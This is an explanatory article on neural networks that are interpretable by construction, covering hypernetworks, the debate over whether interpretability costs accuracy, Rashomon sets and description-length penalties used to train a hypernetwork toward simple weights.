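# Neural networks interpretable by construction: controlling complexity with hypernetworks, and the cost in accuracy

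## Interpretable networks and hypernetworks

A neural network is interpretable by construction when its design or training keeps it in a form people can understand, without a separate explanation added afterwards. Most networks lack this property because they consist of thousands, or in the largest cases trillions, of numbers that are adjusted automatically to get good answers, with no account of what each number does. Researchers have tried several ways to build networks whose numbers are easier to understand. One is to use a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the weights of another network, to produce a family of small networks ranked by complexity. For each approach, it matters how much accuracy the interpretable network loses and whether people can in fact understand it.

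### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying them by weights, adding the results and applying a simple non-linear function, called an activation function. Each hidden neuron, located between the input and output, adds up its weighted inputs, usually with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

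*Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023) includes the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which makes a good first example of a network. The network has one input, two hidden neurons (A and B) and one output. The weight into A is 1, the weight into B is −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. For x = −3, A gives ReLU(−3) = 0, B gives ReLU(3) = 3, and the output is their sum, 3.

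Training sets the weights. Suppose B's outgoing weight starts at 0.5. For the input −3 the network returns 1.5, and the right answer is 3. The loss measures the error, here as the squared difference (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the weight goes to 0.95, the output to 2.85 and the loss to about 0.02. Real training repeats this for all the weights at once, over many examples.

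This procedure does not favour tidy weights. Three hidden neurons with incoming weights 0.4, 0.8 and −1.6 and outgoing weights 1.5, 0.5 and 0.625 also compute |x| exactly. For x = 2 they contribute 1.2, 0.8 and 0, and for x = −3 they contribute 0, 0 and 3. Both networks have zero loss, so training can end at either, and a reader given only the three-neuron weights would need a few minutes to see what the network computes. Larger networks are harder to interpret. Each ReLU neuron can put one bend in the graph of the output, as the lecture notes *Shallow Neural Networks* explain for networks with a single input, so more neurons allow more complicated functions and leave more numbers to account for.

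### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained network produced afterwards by a separate method. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists common forms, including a second network that generates a sentence justifying the answer and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the answer. Post hoc methods are appealing because the original network can take whatever form predicts best. Mechanistic interpretability examines the network much more directly, trying to recover the algorithm inside it from its neurons and connections. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, still class it as post hoc, which fits because it starts from an already trained network.

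The best-known objection to explaining a model after training it comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal that model, and nobody would need the original, so a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere. Even if it reproduces the model's predictions, it can misrepresent how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to estimate whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that cites race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe that the first model uses race.

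*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Good results with human users do not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Users would do better with these highlights because the nonsensical ones would warn them of an error, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out.

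Rudin's remedy is to constrain the form of the model, for instance by allowing only a few terms or by requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Whether such constraints reduce accuracy is disputed. Rudin holds that a model built this way provides its own faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. Their example is attention, a component that assigns a number to each word according to how strongly the model draws on it. Several researchers treated those numbers as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

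Both sides have a point, because one is talking about the complete list of weights and the other about a person's summary of them. The complete list is always faithful, since the weights are the computation, but a summary can be unfaithful, and everyone works from a summary when a network has more than a handful of neurons.

### Running it, naming its parts, predicting it

People may mean quite different things when they call a network interpretable. One meaning is that a person can run the model by hand, stepping through every calculation "in reasonable time", which Lipton calls simulatability. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A linear model with thousands of terms is too large to simulate this way, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a deep decision tree.

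A model can also be interpretable because a person can understand its parts. Lipton calls this decomposability, and it requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Even in a linear model, these meanings are less secure than they seem. Lipton observes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these two properties and by Lipton's third category, algorithmic transparency.

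The remaining ability is to predict what the model will do on inputs the person has not seen. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this into an experiment called forward simulation, in which people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related test, they must say what change to the input would change the output.

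The three-neuron network above shows that a person can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone with a calculator can run it. Naming the role of each part is harder, because two of its neurons split one function unequally for no reason. Someone who has been told that the network returns the absolute value can predict its output perfectly without seeing its weights.

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that many researchers test none of this. They declare a class of models interpretable, pick a measurable stand-in such as the number of terms, and optimise that. The complaint applies fairly strongly to networks that are interpretable by construction, because training needs a quantity to minimise and so has to use a stand-in for human understanding.

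### A readable network that contains nothing new

A sure way to get a readable network is to write a program and turn it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on each position separately into feedforward layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention layers. It gives every variable its own direction in the network's working memory, so that no two variables overlap.

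One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. After x, a, c, x the answer is one half. The compiled network's working memory has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds a marker that is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere, and one holds the running fraction. A feedforward layer computes the marker and an attention layer averages it. The programmer named all of these parts beforehand.

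Lindner and colleagues wanted compiled networks for testing interpretability tools, since the program is known and a working tool should recover it. They concede that these networks are not necessarily realistic, and that giving each variable its own direction is wasteful. Liao and colleagues focus on a limitation that is worse for anyone hoping to learn something from a network, which is that a compiled network contains only an algorithm somebody already had. A trained network can find a method no person has thought of, but the method is then hard to work out from the weights. Liao and colleagues wanted networks that could find new methods in a form people could still understand.

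Researchers disagree about how hard it is to work out the methods that trained networks use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team, which had the long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now concentrates more on work that could help safety within about 18 months. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues instead that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses have one main job and that only 2–4% are still not understood.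 If this holds up, and Cammarata presents it only as a working hypothesis, the case for building networks specially to be interpretable weakens for readers who mainly want to name parts. It weakens less for those who want to follow a whole computation by hand, because they would still have a billion parts to trace, even if each were clearly labelled.

### Networks that write the weights of other networks

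Liao and colleagues looked for their middle way in the hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. The name comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), but the idea is older. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that one network could produce changes to the weights of a second. HyperNEAT, from 2009, used evolution to find a small network that takes the coordinates of a connection and returns its weight. Ha and colleagues used gradient descent to train the generating network together with the target network, which does the task.

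A target network f with weights θ maps an input x to the output f(x; θ). Ordinary training adjusts θ directly. A hypernetwork g generates these weights as θ = g(z; φ), where z is a short list of numbers and φ is the hypernetwork's own weights. Training still computes the loss from the target network's outputs, but backpropagates the gradient through θ to adjust φ. Chauhan and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* that the target network can have exactly the same architecture in both cases, and that only the way its weights are obtained differs.

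Ha and colleagues' smallest experiment shows the economy of this. They trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. Its second layer had 7 × 7 × 16 × 16 = 12,544 weights, and a hypernetwork produced all of them from a list of four numbers. It worked in two steps:

- Sixteen small linear maps turned the four numbers into sixteen different lists of four. These maps have 16 × (4 × 4 + 4) = 320 parameters.
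- One further linear map, the same for all sixteen lists, turned each list into a slice of 784 weights. This map has 784 × (4 + 1) = 3,920 parameters.

So 4,240 parameters and four input numbers stood in for 12,544 weights. Accuracy was 99.24%, against 99.28% with ordinary training.

Most of the saving comes from the shared map. So does the regularity, because a rule that generates many weights cannot treat each one as a special case. Suppose a network has four inputs and two groups of four hidden neurons, and let the weight from input i to neuron j of a group be s × ReLU(1 − |i − j|), with s = 1 in one group and s = −1 in the other. The weight is s when i = j and zero otherwise. This formula sets all 32 weights, and the result is the two-neuron absolute-value network from earlier, repeated once for each input. With a hundred inputs, the same formula would set 20,000 weights, and understanding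 one pair of neurons would be enough to understand them all. If training can adjust only two numbers in the rule, say the 1 and the size of s, it can reach only a two-dimensional subset of the 32-dimensional space of possible weights.

Liao and colleagues rely on this effect. Their hypernetwork receives each weight's location (its layer and the neurons it connects) and applies the same operations at every location, which they compare to an image network sliding one filter across a whole picture. They add a setting that controls how complicated the generated weights may be.

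Regular weights are not necessarily readable, however. A random-number generator also follows a short rule, yet its output looks like noise. The digit-recognition layer of Ha and colleagues had a compact description, but this didn't let anyone name its parts. The researchers were not aiming for interpretability. In image recognition they wanted fewer parameters, and on a harder set of photographs they cut a network from 2.236 million parameters to 0.148 million while the error rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and normally reuse the same weights at every step, they wanted better predictions, so they let a hypernetwork change the weights as the sequence went along. On a standard test of predicting text character by character, this lowered the average loss to 1.265 bits per character, from 1.312 for an ordinary network of the same width.

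Later researchers have mostly kept to practical uses. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes hypernetworks that take a task description or the layout of an architecture as input and return suitable weights. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) states that a single hypernetwork encodes a family of related networks, and that changing its input selects another member. This matters for interpretability because, if the input is a penalty on complexity, the family ranges from simple, crude networks to intricate, accurate ones, and a reader can start with the simplest.

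Researchers have not settled on what counts as simple. Their definitions include weights with a short description, as in the work of Liao and colleagues; a linear rule that a hypernetwork generates for each input; few connections, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025); internal units with names; and a structure that other people can rebuild.

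## Does interpretability have to cost accuracy?

Each of these definitions of simplicity rules out some networks, and these may be the most accurate ones. According to *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), some researchers expect transparent models to predict less accurately because they are simpler, while others reply that such losses seldom appear in practice. They disagree partly because they use the word "cost" to mean several different things.

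### What a trade-off would look like

For a given measure of complexity, such as the number of terms in a model, let E(c) be the lowest error on new data that any model of complexity c or less can reach. E(c) never rises as c grows, because raising the limit only adds models to choose from. Lowering the limit involves a trade-off if it raises E, and the increase in E is the accuracy lost. If E stays the same, the extra complexity did not improve the best achievable accuracy.

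Suppose five models predict whether a borrower will repay. They have 3, 6, 10, 20 and 40 terms, and on new data they are wrong about 12%, 8%, 9%, 7.9% and 7.5% of borrowers, respectively. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model does better on complexity or error without doing worse on the other. The ten-term model is not on the frontier, because the six-term model is both smaller and more accurate, but the other four are. When error is plotted against the number of terms, the frontier drops steeply between 3 and 6 terms and is nearly flat afterwards. Compared with the 40-term model, a reader who can follow six terms gives up half a percentage point of accuracy, while a reader who can follow only three gives up 4.5 points. How much accuracy is lost to interpretability therefore depends largely on where the curve flattens and whether people can still follow the models there.

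Rudin expresses the choice between such models as minimising a single quantity, the training error plus λ × size, where λ is the extra error a designer would accept to remove one term. If the errors above are training errors, the six-term model has the lowest score when λ = 0.01 (0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14), and the 40-term model has the lowest when λ = 0.0001. No value of λ selects the 20-term model, although it is on the frontier, because its improvement over six terms is too small for its size. Trying many values of λ can therefore miss some of the best compromises. The setting that Liao and colleagues added to their hypernetwork plays the same role as λ.

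### Four costs that look alike

A simple model may be unable to express the right function. If the task is to compute |x| for inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the best straight line is flat at 1.5, and more data or longer training will not improve it.

Training may also fail to find a function that the model can express. This can happen with the earlier two-neuron network for |x| if its neurons have no biases, its weights start small and its outgoing weights start positive. If both incoming weights also start positive, both neurons return zero for every negative input. Those inputs then contribute nothing to the gradient, so training never fits that half of the function. If both start negative, the same happens for positive inputs. With random signs, training fails from half of all starting points. With ten neurons, it fails only when all ten signs agree, which happens once in 512 starts.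 A researcher who tried each size once could easily conclude that the task needs ten neurons, even though two are enough.

The remedy here is to restart the two-neuron network until it succeeds, which takes two attempts on average. Larger problems can require an enormous amount of extra computing. Rudin describes an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best rule list, a short chain of if-then rules. Even for a fairly small dataset, checking every possible list might take a laptop until the end of the universe. CORELS uses theorems to discard most of the possibilities, and it found the optimal list for one dataset of criminal records in under a minute. Other searches have no such shortcut yet. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, imagine a decision tree that can choose from a large library of functions at every branch, with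 a penalty for complicated ones. They expect it to be expressive and readable but extremely inefficient to train.

The remaining disadvantage is lower accuracy on new data, which is what people usually mean by the trade-off. The other three can occur without it. For example, a model that cannot express jagged functions loses no accuracy if the true function is smooth, and a slow search can still find an excellent model.

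### The argument for a trade-off

The case for expecting lower accuracy has three premises:

1. Interpretable models are a subset of all the models available.
2. The most accurate model lies outside that subset.
3. Training and the data are good enough to find it.

If all three hold, anyone who insists on an interpretable model gets a higher error than someone who doesn't.

Most people accept that interpretable models are a subset of all models, but they disagree widely about what that subset includes. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate prediction generally needs complex models, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was grading CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds a tree by rules of thumb and never optimises the whole. On this account,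 the B reflects CART's failure to find better trees rather than a weakness of trees in general. Current algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These add up one curve for each input, instead of one straight line as in a linear model. A curve can show, for example, that the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again falls with age and then levels off. Including such models brings the best interpretable model closer to the best model overall, but it doesn't always close the gap. For example, no additive model can represent the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In any additive model, the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0), but for this function the sums are 0 and 2. Adding terms for pairs of inputs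 solves this case, but Seet and colleagues note that the number of possible terms grows exponentially once larger groups of inputs matter.

The limit on a model could also be how well people understand its inputs, rather than its size. Rossberg and colleagues asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. They took the ten most predictive inputs, kept the five that people rated most understandable, and report that accuracy remained high. They have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help anyone.

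### Is the most accurate model always a complicated one?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. The best-known example compares a three-rule list from CORELS with COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules are as accurate as the best possible black box. But Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods also do about as well as interpretable ones on this task.

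Rudin quotes an older example from credit scoring. In a 2001 reply to Breiman, Bruce Hoadley of the company Fair, Isaac wrote that an interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data.

Rudin's general explanation uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training error is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of 11% or less is in the set. When the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

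*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which at least one simple model is probably among the good ones. The first case is artificial and treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 almost certainly includes a good one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models to be equally sure. Real simple models are not a random sample, so a more realistic case uses two other conditions. Small changes to a model's predictions must cause only small changes in its error, and every complex model must have a simple one close to it. Then, if the good models fill a region wider than the gaps between simple models, at least one simple model is among them.

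They also prove a bound for cases where some simple model's error on new data is within γ of the complex family's best. For errors between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the lowest training error among the simple models exceeds that best error by at most γ + √(ln(1/ε)/2n), with probability at least 1 − ε. With γ at one percentage point, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 2.2 points. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns data outside the sample. As an indirect check, they recommend running several very different algorithms. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this as a rule of thumb.

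Noisy labels are one reason the Rashomon set can be large. Suppose each yes-or-no label is flipped with probability ρ. A model with error e now has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If ρ is 0.2, errors of 10% and 14% become 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of three points, the second model is now in the Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also considers how the analyst responds to noise. Noise makes the loss vary more from example to example, so training results become a worse guide to performance on new data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share are good. Semenova, Chen and colleagues found that simpler families had larger shares of good models on 19 datasets, and that adding noise to real data reduced the best depth for a decision tree.

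This is good evidence for medical, financial and criminal records, where chance affects the outcome. It applies less well to images, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems and that very complex networks dominate vision and language. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also concedes that it is easy to construct cases with an extremely small Rashomon set. Rudin counts language among the noise-free problems, but this seems doubtful for next-word prediction, since the same sentence can continue in many ways. Large networks are still far more accurate there, so noise evidently doesn't guarantee that a simple model will come close to a complex one.

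Different neural networks can also compute the same function, so equally good models can exist even without noise. The two-neuron and three-neuron networks for |x| both have zero error, but one is much easier to understand. Semenova and colleagues count such networks as separate members of the Rashomon set even though their predictions agree. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read the weights, because if an easily understood version exists, they can choose it without losing accuracy.

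### When a simpler model wins on limited data

The trade-off argument also assumes that there is enough data to find the best model. A trained model's error is the sum of the lowest error any predictor could achieve, the approximation error (the extra error of the best model in the chosen family) and the estimation error (the further error from picking a model using a finite sample). The invented figures below illustrate the effect of limited data, assuming that estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

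| | Simple family | Complex family |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 10% | 10% |
| Approximation error | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Estimation error, 200 examples | 1 point | 6 points |
| **Total, 200 examples** | **13%** | **16.5%** |
| Estimation error, 20,000 examples | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| **Total, 20,000 examples** | **12.1%** | **11.1%** |

The complex family contains the better model in both cases, but training is unlikely to find it with only 200 examples. The two families perform equally well at about 2,200 examples. Beyond that, the simple family performs worse because of its approximation error, which more data will not remove.

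A neural network's parameter count is a poor guide to its estimation error. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that a very flexible model can avoid overfitting if its built-in biases suit the data. Optimisation can also fail to find the best model of a given type, and this often hurts simple models more than flexible ones. Rudin acknowledges that constraints such as sparsity make optimisation harder, and that quick heuristics may return 200 logical conditions where five would do.

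The argument also relies on a fixed dataset. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. But a team could clean its data with an interpretable model and then deploy a complicated one, so this is a stronger reason to build interpretable models than to use them for the final predictions.

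### The claim that the trade-off is an artefact

The boldest recent claim comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, who call the trade-off an artefact of model design. Their theory concerns models that use concepts, meaning properties people have names for, such as "round". They require three things of an interpretable model:

- The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If the user judges one apple rounder than another, the model must score it higher for roundness.
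- The output depends on the concepts alone, so it cannot change while they stay the same.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can reason about. A weighted sum may qualify, but a rule with a thousand conditions does not.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that these requirements can reduce accuracy. The model computes its concepts from the input, so the concepts cannot carry more information about the answer than the input does, and often carry less. To recover the lost information, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual, an unconstrained component that takes the whole input and makes its own contribution to the prediction. During training, they block the residual from influencing the concept part, so switching the residual off should leave the same model as training on concepts alone. They also encourage the full model to respond to a change in a concept exactly as the concept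 part would.

They tested this on small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of very simple stories, with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary network. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their own design did best among the interpretable models. They summarise this as matching the ordinary network, which is a stronger claim than the detailed results support. Their model was also larger, with 6.02 million parameters against 4.21 million for the ordinary one.

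The concepts still had some influence, since switching on a group of related ones more than doubled the probability of the associated words, about as much as in the model without a residual. But when Barbiero and colleagues switched the residual off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore comes from the residual, which nobody can read. The full model also breaks their second requirement, since the residual can change the output while every concept stays fixed. They have shown that an accurate network can have a readable part, which is useful for steering it, but not that a fully readable network can be as accurate.

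Another of their experiments suggests that interpretability can reduce accuracy. Steerling-8B, a much larger language model, has about 33,000 human-labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on around 500 of them, which is still too many for a person to inspect. When the researchers cut the number to 16, the model's predictions got worse, although it had not been trained to work with so few. The researchers did not test whether people could predict the behaviour of any of these models or correct it. They think a user study is needed to show that a person can predict a model's behaviour, but not to establish the formal properties.

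### What would settle the question

Gambhir and colleagues take the opposite view, that interpretable models are fundamentally less expressive, by which they mean that the models can reach a smaller range of functions. They liken interpretability to having a short description, and a counting argument shows why requiring a short description must limit expressivity. There are 2^1024 yes-or-no functions of ten yes-or-no inputs but fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost none of the functions can have a description that short.

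This doesn't show that interpretability reduces accuracy, because the functions people want to learn aren't a random selection. Some are simple enough to write on one line, such as Newton's law of gravity. Gambhir and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say the best scientific choice is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough. They also warn that their diagram ranking models by interpretability and expressivity is subjective, so it can't be used as a measurement of the tradeoff between the two.

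To show that interpretability reduces accuracy, researchers would need to define the interpretable family of models before seeing the results, search it thoroughly, and show that an accuracy gap on new data persists as the dataset grows. This is feasible for small decision trees, since algorithms can now list every good sparse tree for a dataset, as Rudin reports. No comparable search exists for neural networks, so a poor result may only mean that training missed a better network. Researchers have measured the trade-off for transformers with few connections, but each measurement reflects what a particular training method achieved and is at best an upper limit on the true loss of accuracy.

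Those who call the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy an artefact would need to produce a network that is as accurate as an unconstrained one on a task such as language and has no uninterpretable component left over. They would also need evidence that people can use the network's structure to predict what it does. One such network would refute the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy, but it would not show how often the loss can be avoided.

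## How a hypernetwork is made to favour simple weights

Liao and colleagues treat a network as simple when its weights have a short description, an idea they take from the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimises the total length of the description of the model and of whatever it fails to predict. To apply the principle during training, they needed a measure of length that changes smoothly with the weights, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

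### Sending a network as a message

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain the principle with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same inputs, such as a set of photographs, but only Alice has the labels. She can send Bob the weights θ of a network and then use the network's predictions to shorten the labels. The length of her message in bits is

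L(θ) − Σ log₂ Q(correct label),

where L(θ) is the length of the weights and Q is the probability that the network gives to each correct label. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Apart from the units, the second term is the loss that researchers normally use to train classifiers.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 1,000 bits to send directly. A small network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 cuts this to 152 bits. If its weights take 300 bits, the total is 452. A large network that raises the probability to 0.99 cuts the labels to about 15 bits, but if its weights take 1,200 bits, the total is about 1,215, which is more than sending the labels directly.

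The result depends heavily on how she writes down the weights. The obvious way is to use 32 bits for each, as computers often do. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculate that a network with a million weights would then take 32 million bits. That is about 200 times the number needed to directly send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs.

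Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write each weight as a fraction instead. The weight 0.1 has a short description, 1/10, while 0.02234 has a longer one, 1117/50,000. A penalty on the size of weights would be lower for 0.02234 because it is the smaller number. Under a penalty on the number of weights, a network could in principle store a whole text in the digits of a single weight. Penalising description length avoids both problems, but gradient descent cannot minimise the length of these fractions, because a tiny change to a weight can make its fraction much longer. Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best ones.

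### Paying for precision

A smoother measure becomes possible if Alice sends approximate weights. Suppose a network works well as long as a certain weight is close to 2. Alice can then send a random value from a distribution q that is centred on 2, and its width shows how much precision the weight needs. Bob has his own distribution p, which describes what he expects before the message arrives. The cost of the weight is the KL divergence from p to q, the average of ln(q/p) over values drawn from q. For two normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

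KL = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²)/(2σₚ²) − ½.

Let q = N(2, 0.1²), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and let p = N(0, 1). The three terms are 2.303, 2.005 and −0.5, so the KL divergence is about 3.8 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is about 5.5 bits. About 2 nats come from the distance between the means and 1.8 from the precision of q. Halving the standard deviation of q to 0.05 would add about 0.7 nats, or one bit. If q and p are the same, the divergence is zero, because Bob could have drawn the value himself.

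*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes one way to send a number whose decimal expansion never ends in only 5.5 bits. Alice and Bob use the same random-number generator to produce the same long list of draws from p. Alice looks for a draw that could pass for a draw from q and sends only its position in the list. With a suitable search method, the message's expected length is close to the KL divergence. But the search time grows exponentially with the KL divergence, and at 200 nats the number of draws to check would have 87 digits. Training therefore draws the weight directly from q, without sending a message, and adds the KL divergence to the loss as if Alice had sent one.

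An older justification, which *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) traces to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, is the bits-back argument. Alice uses some spare random bits to choose one of the acceptable values near 2. Once Bob has the whole message, he can work out q and recover those bits, so they are subtracted from the length of the message. The number of recovered bits equals the entropy of q, as *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) notes, and the remaining length is the KL divergence.

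Blier and Ollivier tested whether such a penalty discourages memorisation by training a network on handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With ordinary training, the network could memorise the random labels. When they penalised the information in the weights, the network no longer memorised the labels, and that information fell to zero. With true labels, the weights accounted for about half of the total description length.

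### From the location of a weight to its value

Liao and colleagues apply the same penalty inside a hypernetwork. Their target network's task is to add up the absolute values of its inputs. It has 16 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output, which gives 816 weights, not counting biases. The hypernetwork keeps a list of numbers for each weight and updates it in four layers, applying the same operations to every list.

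Part of the list describes where the weight is, and always includes the layer number. For a weight in the first layer, it also includes the input the weight comes from, and for a weight in the last layer, the output it leads to. It does not include the hidden neuron's number, which makes sense because swapping two hidden neurons together with all their weights does not change what the network computes.

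With only this information, though, all the weights leaving a given input would have identical lists, and the 48 hidden neurons would be copies of one another. Liao and colleagues therefore add five random numbers to each list so that the hypernetwork can give the neurons different weights.

Information also passes between the lists along the target network's own connections. Each neuron in the target network has an attention component that combines the lists of the weights attached to it, giving some lists more influence than others. The list for the weight from input 3 to hidden neuron 7 can therefore use information from the other weights attached to input 3 and to neuron 7. After several layers, information can travel between weights that have no neuron in common.

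For example, suppose the two weights that leave the input in the two-neuron network for |x| have the random numbers 0.7 and −0.3. The hypernetwork could follow a rule that sets the weight with the larger number to 1, the other to −1, and every weight into the output to 1. With different random numbers, the two neurons might swap, but the network's output would be the same.

Some good networks follow no such rule. Liao and colleagues saw this as a defect in the design so far, since gradient descent may easily find an unstructured network that the hypernetwork could not write. To allow for such networks, they give each weight a second list. One list belongs to the encoder, which has access to learned values for individual weights. The other belongs to the decoder, which alone produces the final weights. Anything the encoder has memorised must therefore pass through a channel between them, in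 these steps:

1. The encoder outputs the means and standard deviations of four normal distributions, which together form q.
2. The decoder outputs its own means and standard deviations, which form p.
3. The system draws four numbers from q and gives them to both sides.
4. It adds the KL divergence between q and p to a running total for the whole network.

In the earlier calculation p was fixed at N(0, 1), but in the real system the decoder learns to produce p from the information it already has. If it can predict from a weight's location and neighbours that the encoder will send a number near 2, it can centre p on 2, which makes the penalty for sending that number almost zero. The penalty therefore applies only to information the decoder could not predict.

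For a rough comparison, suppose that p is N(0, 1), every q has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the channel carries each weight as one number. Sending the untidy three-neuron network for |x| then takes about 14 nats, and sending the two-neuron version takes about 9. If the decoder has learned the rule above, the two-neuron version needs 0 nats.

The last layer produces two numbers for each connection. One is the weight. The other is averaged over all the connections entering a neuron to give that neuron's bias.

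### The price of a nat

Training minimises log(L + β × KL), where L is the target network's error and KL is the running total in nats. The number β is the amount each nat adds to the sum, in units of error. Suppose one target network has an error of 0.12 and a KL of 0 nats, while another has an error of 0.02 and a KL of 200 nats. Their sums, 0.12 and 0.02 + 200β, are equal when β = 0.1/200 = 0.0005. The more accurate network has the lower sum when β is below this value, and the network with zero KL has the lower sum when β is above it.

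The logarithm does not affect this choice, since the smaller sum also has the smaller logarithm, but it does affect how strongly training responds. The slope of log(S) is the slope of S divided by S, so cutting the sum from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the logarithm as much as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05. Without the logarithm, cases with large sums would dominate training when β varies enormously, as it does in the work of Liao and colleagues, who examined values from 10⁻¹² to 1.

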